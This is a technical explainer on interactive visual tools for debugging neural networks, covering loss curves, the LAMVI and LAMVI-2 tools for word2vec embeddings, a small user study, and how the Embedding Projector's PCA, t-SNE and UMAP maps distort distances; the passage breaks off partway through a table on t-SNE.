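# Interactive visual tools for inspecting and debugging neural networks

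## What visual inspection tools for neural networks do

Interactive visual tools for inspecting neural networks are programs that record what a network computes, or how it behaves, and draw the record on a screen where a person can search it. Developers use them to find faults and to decide what to change: the training data, the training settings, the network's design or its input text.

### A small network and one training step

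A neural network is a set of simple arithmetic units, joined in layers, whose numerical settings come from data. Suppose a program must rate fruit as ripe (1) or unripe (0) from two measurements, redness and softness. A very small network for this has two inputs, two units in the middle and one output. Each middle unit multiplies every input by a number, called a weight, and adds the products. It passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative, and the number it passes on is called its activation. The two middle units form a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. Large networks have many hidden layers, often with thousands of units each, and most units also add a constant, which this example omits.

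Let unit A have a weight of 1 for redness and −1 for softness, and unit B the reverse. The output unit gives both a weight of 0.5. For a fruit with redness 2 and softness 1:

A = max(0, 1 × 2 − 1 × 1) = 1

B = max(0, −1 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0

output = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The fruit is in fact ripe, so the right answer is 1. A loss function turns the error into one number, here the squared difference: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Training lowers this number by small steps. For each weight the computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and then applies a rule:

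new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.1, the output's weight for A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and A's own weights change from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.95. For the same fruit, A's activation is now 1.25, the network's output is 0.75, and the loss drops to 0.0625. The weights into and out of B stay the same because B's sum was negative, so a slight change in them would not change the output.

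The usual method for finding the slopes is backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues' 2018 survey, *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*). In practice, the computer handles a batch of examples at each step, called a training iteration. A full pass through the data is an epoch. The learning rate is a hyperparameter because the developer picks it in advance.

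### What a loss curve leaves out

Developers usually follow training on a line chart of the loss. TensorBoard, the display program that Google supplies with its TensorFlow library, fills much of its screen with these charts and updates them during training. According to Hohman and colleagues, the charts are good for telling whether the network has begun to learn at all, is nearing its best performance, or has started to memorise its training examples.

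The loss curve is much less helpful for finding causes. Suppose that every fruit in the grower's training set is redder than it is soft. Unit B then outputs zero for all of them and its weights never change, yet the loss can fall steadily because the network can still learn through unit A. The curve would not show the developer that half of the hidden layer is inactive, or that the data contain no soft, pale fruit. A test set from the same orchard would have the same gap. A chart of activations with one row per unit would show a blank row for B, and a scatterplot of redness against softness would show an empty region.

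A bad loss curve is also hard to interpret. Loss that doesn't fall may come from a learning rate that is too high or too low, wrong labels, a programming error or idle units, and each needs a different fix. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) explain the problem using information theory in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. A summary statistic compresses the data so much that it leaves great uncertainty about what to change, and to what. A visualization compresses the data less and still takes far less effort to read than the raw numbers. This argument is theoretical, and it holds only if the visualization keeps the detail that matters.

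The survey by Hohman and colleagues describes a case in which Robinson and colleagues trained a network to estimate population from satellite images. When they mapped its errors, three of the places with large errors were an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World. All three have many buildings and signs of activity but no registered residents. An average error would have included these places, but nobody could have learned from it why the estimates were wrong.

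### Learning from reward

Some of the tools in later sections deal with reinforcement learning, in which no one supplies right answers. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, observes its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the total future reward from the present situation. This total usually gives later rewards less weight by adding the reward now, γ times the next reward, γ² times the one after, and so on, where γ is slightly below 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy earns more. The usual progress chart plots reward per episode. It has the same weakness as a loss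 curve, because an agent that collects ten one-point coins gets the same score as one that takes a single ten-point prize. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, that a policy draws on past experience and often aims at outcomes many steps away, so explaining one action on one screen cannot reveal the policy. Tools for agents therefore have to show sequences of steps.

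### Visual analytics and its working loop

In visual analytics, a person analyzes data using linked interactive displays driven by computation on that data. La Rosa and colleagues trace the term to Thomas and Cook, who called it "the science of analytical reasoning supported by interactive visual interfaces". A printed heat map of an image is not visual analytics, because the reader cannot interact with it.

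Most of the tools follow the same sequence, which begins with logging. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the logging code a "listener" and lists seven things it can capture: the input data, the training settings, the network's structure, its weights, its momentary internal state (such as activations), its outputs, and how any of these change over time.

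The log of activations is generally too big to draw in full. A network with 10,000 units, run on 50,000 inputs after each of 100 epochs, produces 50 billion activations. The program therefore summarises them. It may average over classes, group similar items, or compute a projection, which shows high-dimensional vectors as points in two or three dimensions. Every summary discards some information, so it can hide a fault.

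The program then shows the summaries in several linked views. When the user selects a cluster of points in one view, the others mark the same items, perhaps as photographs or as rows in a table of activations. Designers have long followed Ben Shneiderman's rule: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Keim and colleagues later added automatic analysis before the overview, because a plain overview of a large dataset may show nothing useful. Xing and colleagues coded 184 papers from the IEEE VIS conference between 2016 and 2025 and found selection in 90.2 per cent, details on demand in 66.3 per cent and filtering in 58.7 per cent.

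Users form a hypothesis about the fault from what they see, change something, retrain or rerun the network, and look again. Bilal and colleagues did this with Blocks, their tool for image classifiers. They tabulated how often a network mistook each class of photograph for each other class. When they sorted the table, the errors clustered within families of related classes. They then built this hierarchy of classes into the network's training. The network trained faster and became more accurate, according to Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*.

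Surveys differ on how often people use these tools to refine a model. Wang and colleagues divide the tools' purposes into understanding, diagnosing and refining a model, and found that comparatively few of the 143 papers they reviewed reached refinement. Xing and colleagues found that 60.3 per cent of the papers they reviewed report a concrete action that the tool itself supports, 12.5 per cent an action outside the tool, 12 per cent only an imagined action and 15.2 per cent none. Part of the difference arises because Wang and colleagues counted only refinement through the data, whereas Xing and colleagues counted any change. In the 118 model-development workflows that Xing and colleagues examined, the most common change was to hyperparameters (39), followed by the input variables (28), the choice of training samples (25) and the data themselves (20). Both surveys rely on what toolmakers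 chose to report, and an action reported in a paper may not have improved the network.

### Three distinctions

The tools differ in whether they show a network's internals or only its behaviour. An internal view draws weights, activations or quantities computed from them, so it has to be designed for a particular kind of network. A behavioural view needs only inputs and outputs, and works even when the user cannot obtain the model's weights. In the fruit example, a behavioural tool exposes the fault if someone thinks to test a soft, pale fruit. An internal tool exposes the idle unit without that test, though the user still has to work out why it is idle. Wu and colleagues found that 93.8 per cent of 128 papers displayed outputs, and that much less work covered inner mechanisms, with a decline in recent years. The papers on structure and internal state drew more citations per year than would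 be expected from their number.

The tools also differ in when they are used. A tool used during training usually runs in a browser beside the training program and refreshes after each epoch, so a developer can stop a failing run early and save computing time. A tool used after training works on the finished network. It may also go back over the run using saved copies of the weights, but what the developer learns then can only help the next run. La Rosa and colleagues found live observation of training "barely present" among the 67 systems they reviewed, partly because they excluded systems that only monitor or improve performance.

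Finally, tools differ in whether they only display the network or also let the user intervene, by deliberately changing an input, an activation or a weight to test its effect. Of the 67 systems, La Rosa and colleagues class 37 as display only, 20 as letting users edit inputs, and 10 as letting them alter the model itself. A display can show that a unit is active whenever the network answers "ripe", but not whether the unit helps produce that answer. The user can test this by setting the unit to zero and running the network again. In the small network after its training step, zeroing unit A takes the output for the example fruit from 0.75 to 0, and zeroing unit B changes nothing. This result holds only for that fruit, and for a soft, pale one the roles of A and B would be reversed.

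### How the field's questions changed

Researchers were drawing networks as diagrams of nodes and weighted links by 2005. Hohman and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2018, credit the later surge of interest largely to Zeiler and Fergus, who traced activations in an image classifier back to the pixels that caused them and used the resulting images to improve the network. The survey sorted the field by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. A typical entry would describe developers (who) looking at activations (what) in a projection (how) after training (when) to interpret what a model has learned (why) in some area of application (where). At the time, most of the work concerned image classifiers, and few tools for developers were widely used, with TensorBoard the main exception.

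Xing and colleagues surveyed how a person's knowledge gets back into the model, and found that the networks being studied have changed. Image classifiers and recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, dominated the early years. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, took over from 2022. Typed prompts, absent from these tools before 2022, spread quickly as a way of steering a model. Xing and colleagues roughly estimate that tools aimed purely at model development fell from about 80 per cent of the total in 2016–18 to about 50 per cent in 2022–25, while those for models already in use rose from about 10 to about 30 per cent. Many users of the newer tools change the prompt and run the model again rather than retraining it. La Rosa and colleagues measured a median delay of four years between the first publication of a model and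 that of a visual tool for explaining it. For transformers, the delay was two years.

What these tools display has also changed for language models. According to *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for checking automatic descriptions of a model's internals, early systems showed the memory of recurrent networks and then attention patterns, the weights that determine how much a model draws on other words in a text. Recent systems let people search single units or features (units or directions in the activations that respond to something a person can name) using descriptions written by another program. Because such a search starts from a prompt or concept the user already has in mind, it is better for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unsuspected one.

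## LAMVI and LAMVI-2: watching and comparing word-embedding models

LAMVI, short for Language Model Visual Inspector, is a browser program for debugging word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that related words lie close together. *Visual Tools for Debugging Neural Language Models* (Rong and Adar, 2016) presents LAMVI as a tool for developers who can recognize a good answer. The developer types a word, looks at the words the model places nearest to it, and tries to work out why a wrong word ranks above a right one. A successor, LAMVI-2, lets developers compare many trained models side by side. Both tools display word2vec, a network simple enough that a reader can work through most of the displays by hand.

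### How word2vec learns word vectors

The skip-gram version of word2vec learns to predict the words that appear near a given word in a text. For example, in the phrase "his wife and daughters came", with a window of two words on each side, the model should predict "his", "and" and "daughters" from "wife".

The model stores two vectors for every word. It uses the input vector when predicting from the word and the output vector when predicting the word itself. The network has one input unit per word in the vocabulary, and only the current word's unit is on, so the hidden layer copies that word's input vector. After training, developers usually keep the input vectors as the embedding.

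To score a possible neighbour, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors: it multiplies them component by component and adds the results. In the basic version, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of c given w = exp(c · w) / sum of exp(v · w) over every word v in the vocabulary

Here w is the current word's input vector, while c and v are output vectors. Training raises the average logarithm of this probability over all the neighbouring pairs in the text. The trouble is the sum, which has between 100,000 and 10 million terms and has to be computed for each pair. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier task called negative sampling, in which the model learns to tell the real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. For one real neighbour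 c and k random words n₁ to nₖ, the loss is

E = −log σ(c · w) − log σ(−n₁ · w) − … − log σ(−nₖ · w)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low when the real neighbour has a large positive dot product with w and the random words have large negative ones.

This method has several hyperparameters. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small datasets and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew each word with probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance than using frequency alone. They also randomly discarded common words from the training text, with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's frequency and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences.

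Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derived how each training pair moves the vectors. The slope of the loss with respect to w is

(σ(c · w) − 1) × c + σ(n₁ · w) × n₁ + … + σ(nₖ · w) × nₖ

Suppose c is the vector for "daughters" and its dot product with w is 2, while n, the vector for a single random word, has a dot product of 1 with w. Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(1) about 0.73, the slope is −0.12c + 0.73n. Training moves w against the slope, so "wife" moves a little towards "daughters" and much more away from the random word. Rong compares the process to strings that drag each vector back and forth until it settles. Words that appear near the same words get similar updates, so their input vectors end up pointing in similar directions even if they never occur together.

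Cosine similarity is the usual measure of that likeness. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Mikolov and colleagues used it to test arithmetic on word vectors. They took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain" and added "France", and the nearest word was "Paris".

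### The "wife" and "husband" example

Rong and Adar explain LAMVI through an imagined developer, Alice, who has trained word2vec on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* with the default settings. She looks up the nearest neighbours of "wife" and expects "husband" at the top, but "engagement" and "marriage" rank above it.

Alice inspects the vectors of these words and uses LAMVI to find the context words that contributed most to the wrong neighbours. She opens a concordance, a list of text snippets that shows where those context words appear relative to "wife". Many of them are further from "wife" than the context words that contributed to "husband", so she narrows the context window and retrains. LAMVI tracks the rank of "husband" during the new run, and the word settles in first place after a few iterations.

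The repair is plausible because a wide window takes in more words related to a passage's general subject, and in Austen "wife", "engagement" and "marriage" share a subject. A narrow window keeps the words right beside "wife", many of which could also appear beside "husband".

Even so, one retraining is weak evidence that the window was the cause. A new run normally has new random starting values and new random words for the negative samples. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that repeated runs of the same method produce different vectors and so different scores on word tests. Alice would need several models at each window size to see how often "husband" comes first. She also cannot judge from a single list of neighbours how reliable the ranking is. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) observe in *Posterior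 Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that standard word2vec gives one vector per word and no measure of uncertainty. They mention an earlier remedy, the bootstrap, which retrains the model repeatedly on resampled text. It takes orders of magnitude more computing than a single run, but it would be feasible with one novel as the training text.

A window that suits "wife" may also give worse results for other words that Alice never looked up. Rong and Adar warn that a developer can fit the model to the few cases on the screen, and say developers should keep a separate benchmark of overall performance. The 2016 version of LAMVI did not include one.

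### Watching ranks during training

In the rank display, the developer enters a query word and picks other words to watch. As training proceeds, LAMVI sorts the vocabulary by similarity to the query and plots the position of each watched word. In one of Rong and Adar's screenshots, the query is "looked", and "listened" rises from a random position to near the top and stays there, as a developer would hope.

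Rong and Adar link three other patterns to likely faults. If a good word settles at a low rank, the text may contain too few relevant examples. If a bad word settles at a high rank, the text may contain too much noise. If several watched words keep rising and falling in rank, the learning rate or the schedule for reducing it may be wrong, though noisy text can have the same effect.

A result from Mikolov and colleagues fits the explanation for low ranks. When they cut their training text from 33 billion words to 6 billion, accuracy on a test of analogies between phrases fell from 72 to 66 per cent. A single novel is far smaller, so a developer who trains on one should expect good words to stall in the rankings because the text has too few examples of them.

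Swinging ranks are harder to diagnose. Lowering the learning rate and running again does not cleanly separate a high learning rate from noisy text as the cause, because smaller steps also damp the swings that noisy text produces. The developer still has to read the text. Rong and Adar claim only that the display narrows the possibilities and suggests where to look next.

Another drawback of ranks is that they depend on every other word. "Husband" can keep a steady cosine of 0.6 with "wife" and still drop ten places because ten other words have moved past it. When many words have nearly equal similarities, tiny differences may also cause large jumps in rank. Plotting the cosine beside the rank would let the developer tell these cases apart.

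### Hidden units and pairs of words

LAMVI draws a word's vector as a heatmap, a grid in which each cell's colour shows the value of one component. Since the hidden layer copies the input vector, these values are also the activations of the hidden units when the word is the input. According to Rong and Adar, the cells in a well-configured run start with random colours, then a few darken as their values approach 1 or −1 and most fade towards 0. Values that grow without limit suggest that the learning rate is too high, and other departures from the usual pattern may come from bad starting values or a programming error.

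A cell's position in the grid has no meaning. Rong and Adar arranged the components in rows and columns to save space and make patterns easier to notice, but they acknowledge that the user may "spot a pattern that isn't there", because human vision automatically groups neighbouring shapes. A dark block in one corner of the grid, for example, results only from the arbitrary order in which the program numbered the components.

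To examine why two words are close, LAMVI multiplies their vectors component by component and draws the products as another heatmap. Consider two words with the vectors (0.8, 0.1, −0.5) and (0.7, −0.3, −0.6):

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03

(−0.5) × (−0.6) = 0.30

The products add up to a dot product of 0.83. The vectors have lengths of about 0.95 and 0.97, so the cosine is about 0.90. The first component contributes 0.56, roughly two thirds of the dot product, and its cell would be the darkest in the heatmap. The developer can click on a cell to list the words most active on that component and get an idea of the topic the pair shares. For "darcy" and "bennet", Rong and Adar expect the shared influences to include "mr." and "mrs.".

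The arithmetic is right, but a component's share of the dot product can overstate its effect on the similarity. The first component supplies two thirds of the dot product, yet deleting it from both vectors lowers the cosine only from 0.90 to 0.79, because the vectors also get shorter.

A deeper problem with the topic labels is that the training loss depends on the vectors only through dot products between input and output vectors, so rotating all of them together leaves the loss unchanged. Rotating the first and third axes of the example by 45 degrees changes the two vectors to about (0.21, 0.10, −0.92) and (0.07, −0.30, −0.92). Their cosine is still 0.90, but their coordinate-by-coordinate products are quite different.

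| | First component | Second component | Third component | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Rotated axes | 0.015 | −0.03 | 0.845 | 0.83 |

The first component now supplies less than 2 per cent of the total. The loss is the same with either set of axes, so the starting values determine which one training produces. If the developer rotated all the starting values and ran the same training steps, the finished vectors would be rotated in the same way. The healthy pattern of a few dark cells among many pale ones also depends on the axes, since a rotation can spread one large value over many components. Exploding values are a more reliable sign, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

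This freedom is common among embeddings. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that, in models that pass embeddings to a prediction layer, rotating the coordinates and adjusting that layer to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

The lists of words can still look convincing because LAMVI picks words that both score highly on the chosen component and are close to the query by cosine. Closeness to the query alone nearly guarantees a sensible list, since the near neighbours of "darcy" will mostly be other characters whichever cell the developer clicks. The developer could check this by making the same list for a random direction in the vector space. If that list looked just as coherent, the developer would have no reason to think that the component stood for anything.

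Rotations preserve cosines, but Carrington and colleagues show that the loss also permits changes that do not. For example, halving the first component of every input vector and doubling the first component of every output vector leaves all the dot products between input and output vectors unchanged, so the model's predictions and loss stay the same. But the cosine of the example pair falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The cosine between the first word and a third word with the vector (0.3, 0.1, −0.6) rises from 0.85 to 0.91, which makes the third word the first word's nearest neighbour.

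Carrington and colleagues conclude that one embedding may outscore another on word tests largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. The neighbour lists a LAMVI user sees therefore depend on that choice as well as on the text and the loss. We can't infer from this how often ordinary training produces a swap like the one above, because a run that starts from small random values reaches only some of the permitted solutions.

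Researchers can remove this freedom by adding constraints. Yrjänäinen and colleagues explain that penalizing the size of the vectors, as Mu and colleagues proposed, rules out the stretching but not the rotations. Yrjänäinen and colleagues rule out both by fixing the output vectors of as many words as there are components. A developer could then compare single components between runs, but the axes would still depend on which vectors the researchers fixed, and an axis might not match a topic.

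### Ranking training sentences

The word-pair heatmap describes the finished vectors. To show how training produced them, LAMVI logs each training example that changes a watched word's vector and ranks the examples by contribution. Rong and Adar define the contribution as the length of the gradient, ‖∂E/∂w‖. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss E with respect to the components of w, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The developer sees the context words with the largest contributions and can open the sentences they came from.

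This is probably the most useful part of LAMVI for finding mistakes in the text. A developer who sees that "mr." often contributes to "darcy" might join "mr. darcy" into a single item to distinguish it from "mrs. darcy". LAMVI also displays the learning rate and the contribution for each pass over a sentence. If the program has discarded too many occurrences of an informative word, the developer can change the setting that controls how often it discards common words.

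One weakness of using the gradient's length to measure influence, though, is that it leaves out direction. Suppose a sentence pulls "wife" towards the output vector of some context word when their dot product is 0. The gradient is −0.5 times that vector. Later, the same context word turns up as a random negative sample, again with a dot product near 0, and the gradient is +0.5 times the same vector. Both examples rank equally high, yet together they leave "wife" almost where it started. Rong's picture of a vector dragged back and forth describes this kind of cancellation.

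Chance also affects the score. In the earlier calculation, the gradient was −0.12c + 0.73n. If c and n are at right angles and each has length 1, the gradient has a length of about 0.74. Without the random word, its length would be 0.12. Rong and Adar's definition uses the gradient of the whole loss, so the example with "daughters" would look about six times as influential because of a word that never appeared in the sentence.

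The learning rate usually shrinks during a run, so an early example moves the vector further than a late one with the same gradient. LAMVI shows the learning rate next to the contribution, but the user has to combine them. Later steps may also undo an early one.

A more direct way to answer Alice's question would be to measure how much each step changed the similarity between "wife" and "engagement". Adding up the signed changes would let pulls and pushes cancel, as they do in training. The strongest test would be for Alice to delete the suspect sentences, retrain several times and check whether "engagement" drops. Rong and Adar concede that their measure has "many limitations" and list a better one as future work.

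### Comparing models with LAMVI-2

LAMVI ran entirely in the browser, could handle only a small text and vocabulary, and couldn't compare two trained models. In *LAMVI-2*, Rong, Luckson and Adar (2018) report that users changed a hyperparameter, retrained, and soon lost track of how the earlier settings had behaved. The team had also learned from WEVI, Rong's still earlier teaching program, that students cared little about the numbers in a single word's vector and a great deal about which words were close to each other. Most of LAMVI-2's screen therefore shows settings, scores and distances between words.

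Mikolov and colleagues' results show why comparing models is useful. When they thinned out common words, raising the number of random words from 5 to 15 improved accuracy on word analogies from 60 to 61 per cent and lengthened training from 14 to 36 minutes. The same change raised accuracy on phrase analogies from 27 to 42 per cent. A developer who cared only about single words might reasonably choose 5, while one who needed phrases would choose 15. An automatic search can find the best setting for a given score, but someone has to decide which score matters and how much training time it is worth.

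LAMVI-2 plots hyperparameters and scores as parallel coordinates. Each has its own vertical axis, with hyperparameters on the left and scores on the right, and each model is a line that crosses every axis at that model's value. If the lines between two neighbouring axes are roughly parallel, high values on one go with high values on the other, whereas lines that cross in an X show that high values go with low ones. The user can drag along the accuracy axis to select the best models, then follow their lines left to see which hyperparameter values they share. An empty stretch of a hyperparameter axis shows values that nobody has tried.

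In this layout, an axis can have only two neighbours at a time, so the user has to reorder the axes to compare other pairs. With many models, the lines become hard to follow, and Rong and colleagues do not expect users to load more than 30 or 40.

The neighbour heatmap sits between the settings and the scores. Each row is a model, each column is a word, and the colour shows the distance between that word and the query. When the query is "legitimate", the column for "valid" has a single colour because all the models place it close by. The column for "moderate" is split because five of the seven models place it far away and two place it near. The user can select those two rows and check whether the models share a setting. The program can also cluster the rows, which groups models with similar neighbours and makes an unusual model stand out.

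This heatmap has a sounder basis than LAMVI's heatmap of hidden units. Rotation doesn't change cosine distances, so the user can compare them between models whose axes are unrelated. The stretching that Carrington and colleagues describe does change them, and two models with identical settings may still differ on "moderate" by chance. A few rows for models trained with the same settings and different random starts would show the user how much variation to expect.

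When users find a word in the wrong place, they can click on the cell and label the pair as synonyms or antonyms. LAMVI-2 adds the label to the data it uses to score every model. A linked projection shows the query and its neighbours in two dimensions. Rong and colleagues concede that people sometimes over-interpret such maps. The next section covers the distortions behind this concern.

Rong and colleagues tried the tool on text8, a standard text collection, with a range of settings around those used in earlier word2vec work. They varied vector size, window, the number of random words, the use of skip-gram and the use of hierarchical softmax, another shortcut that arranges the vocabulary as a tree. The best model, with 200-component vectors, a window of 5 and 15 random words, scored roughly 28 per cent on word analogies, about the same as an earlier implementation. A sorted table would have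 identified this model just as well. The display also showed that skip-gram with hierarchical softmax improved accuracy but took much longer to train, and that extra training time brought diminishing gains.

### The user test

To test whether LAMVI-2 helps people choose better settings, Rong and colleagues recruited 12 graduate students in computer science and related subjects. Three called themselves beginners in machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned each student to use either LAMVI-2 or typical developer command-line tools. Both groups could enter settings, see scores, look up a word's neighbours and add their own test examples.

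The students had to tune word2vec on 100,000 film reviews. One score measured how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative reviews from only the average of each review's word vectors. The other score used sets of three words, such as "ghastly", "awful" and "delightful". For each set, the program took the cosine between the first word and its synonym and subtracted the cosine between the first word and its antonym. This is a hard test for word2vec because antonyms often occur in similar sentences. The students saw 5 of these sets, and the researchers held back 35 for the final assessment.

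Students could vary five settings: vector size, window, learning rate, the weight given to vectors pretrained on Wikipedia, and a correction based on a dictionary of paraphrases. The researchers trained 374 models in advance so that nobody had to wait. Each student started with 2 models, could load up to 13 more, and then chose one. The scores on held-out data were as follows.

| | Random choice | Command-line tools | LAMVI-2 |
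|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym and antonym score | 0.159 | 0.203 | 0.223 |
| Accuracy on reviews | 0.745 | 0.791 | 0.810 |
| Average of the two | 0.452 | 0.497 | 0.517 |

The LAMVI-2 group did better on both measures, and its best score so far rose faster as its members loaded more models. Its advantage over the command-line group was 0.020, while the command-line group was 0.045 above random choice, so ordinary tools accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement over random choice.

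Rong and colleagues report no significance test and no spread of scores within the groups, so the difference might be luck. With six students in each group, a difference of 0.020 would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the scores within each group had a standard deviation below about 0.016. That is possible, since many students may have ended up with similar models, but one or two students with an unlucky choice could also account for the gap. The LAMVI-2 users in this user study chose slightly better models on average for this task, but the study is too small to establish that other developers would, or to estimate by how much.

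The design also had problems that a larger group would not have solved. The command-line group had no charts at all, which Rong and colleagues call a weak baseline. Any benefit might have come from the parallel coordinates alone, which other tuning programs already offered, and a sortable table might have worked as well. Random choice was also a weak baseline, because the students could try 15 models and keep the best. A fairer comparison would be with a program that tried 15 random settings and kept the one with the highest score on the visible examples.

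The task also suited automatic search unusually well, because the test measured success by a single number, the average of two scores. Rong and colleagues argue that developers need to see the models because real problems involve several goals that no single number captures. The students never had to give up accuracy for speed or decide which errors mattered most, so the results offer little evidence about the kind of decision the team designed LAMVI-2 to support.

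The interviews showed in more detail how people used the displays. Most students in the LAMVI-2 group changed one setting at a time and kept whatever brought the largest gain. One selected high scores on the right of the parallel coordinates and read back to the settings on the left, which confirmed a hunch about three of them. But most were unfamiliar with parallel coordinates and unsure how to select a range. One found it hard to see in the chart that two settings had non-linear effects, with similar results at their lowest and highest values. Several wanted to remove poor models from the screen, although the researchers had expected people to keep them as a record of what to avoid.

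The clearest support for the neighbour heatmap comes from a student who raised the weight of the Wikipedia vectors, saw the colours change across the whole grid, took this as a sign of trouble, and reversed the change. The heatmap gave a quick warning, but the scores were on the same screen, so only a comparison without the heatmap could show whether the student would have caught the mistake anyway.

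## The Embedding Projector: maps of an embedding and what they distort

The Embedding Projector is a browser program from Google that draws an embedding as a cloud of points, one for each word, image or other item. It can show the whole collection, whereas LAMVI-2 maps only a query word and its neighbours. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an engineer who has built an embedding of songs and wants to check that "Whole Lotta Love" is close to "Stairway to Heaven" but not to "Let It Go". The team began by informally interviewing colleagues at Google, who wanted to inspect the neighbours of single items, see large clusters, and find meaningful directions, such as one from male to female words.

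### Using the Projector

The user uploads a text file of vectors and labels, or opens a saved copy of a TensorFlow model's weights, and then chooses a projection. The 2016 version offered PCA, t-SNE and custom axes. When the user clicks a point, the program highlights its nearest neighbours and lists them with their distances in the original embedding. The user can also isolate a group of points and compute a new projection for that group alone. If the data are images, the program can draw each one at its point on a background coloured by its true label, so a handwritten 4 among the 9s stands out.

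To make a custom axis, the user types two searches. The program averages the vectors that match each one, giving a and b, and places every item x along the line between them:

position of x = x · (a − b) / length of (a − b)

Google's *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (2016) shows the 100 nearest neighbours of "See attachments." among 35,000 common email phrases, spread along an axis from "yeah" to "yes". The axis roughly sorts casual phrases from formal ones. Unlike the cells in LAMVI's heatmap, such an axis does not depend on the embedding's arbitrary coordinates, because rotating all the vectors rotates the axis a − b with them. However, any two searches define an axis, and every item gets a position on it even if the axis is meaningless.

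### Why a flat map has to distort

At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. If four words are each 1 away from the other three, like the corners of a triangular pyramid, any flat drawing of them gets at least one of the six distances wrong.

| Arrangement | Distances between the six pairs |
|---|---|
| Original embedding | Six of 1 |
| Square | Four of 1, two of 1.41 |
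| Triangle with the fourth point at its centre | Three of 1, three of 0.58 |

Someone looking at the square would wrongly conclude that words at opposite corners are less related than words at adjacent corners. No flat drawing of four points has a smaller ratio of longest to shortest distance than the square. Three of any four points in a plane form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two. The smallest possible ratio grows with the number of points. An embedding with 300 components can hold 301 words at equal distances from one another, and on a flat map of them the longest distance would be at least 17 times the shortest.

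### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place points

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the flat view in which the points are most spread out. It finds the direction u, of length 1, that maximises

variance along u = average of (u · (x − m))² over all points x

where m is the mean of all the points. The next direction is the one with the most variance at right angles to u, and so on. The Projector computes ten of these directions and lets the user plot any two or three. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance.

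Because a PCA map is a projection, two words are at least as far apart in the embedding as they are on the map, but words that overlap on the map may still differ greatly in a direction it leaves out. If the variance were spread evenly over 300 components, a two-dimensional map would show less than 1 per cent of it.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each point's neighbours close and gives up on most other distances. It starts by measuring how strongly point j counts as a neighbour of point i:

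p(j given i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / sum of exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²) over every other point k

Here d is the distance in the embedding, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i extends. The program picks a separate σ for each point to match a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have. It then adds p(j given i) to p(i given j) and divides by twice the number of points, which gives one value, P(i, j), for each pair. On the map, where e is the distance between two points, the matching value is

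Q(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e(i, j)²), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all pairs

The program moves the points in small steps to reduce

loss = sum of P(i, j) × log(P(i, j) / Q(i, j)) over all pairs

Separating true neighbours increases the loss sharply. A pair with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.01 adds 0.23. If the values are swapped, so that the map puts two unrelated points together, the pair's own term is −0.02. That mistake increases the loss only because the Q values must add up to 1, so a higher Q for this pair leaves less for the true neighbours.

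UMAP, a method from 2018, also prioritises keeping neighbours together. Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP* that it first links each point to its neighbours in a weighted graph. How far a point's links reach depends on the distance to its nth nearest neighbour. UMAP then looks for a flat layout whose graph is as similar as possible. The user sets n and the minimum distance between points in the layout. UMAP's main advantage is speed. It projected 70,000 images of digits in under 3 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for a common version of t-SNE.

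### How people misread the maps

Wattenberg and Viégas, who worked on the Projector, tested t-SNE with Johnson on artificial data whose structure they knew. Their results, published in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), include the following.

| Data | t-SNE map |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one 10 times as spread out as the other | Two clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, with one gap 5 times as wide as another | Good spacing at perplexity 50, equal gaps at lower values |
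| Three clusters of 200 points | Poor spacing at every perplexity tried |
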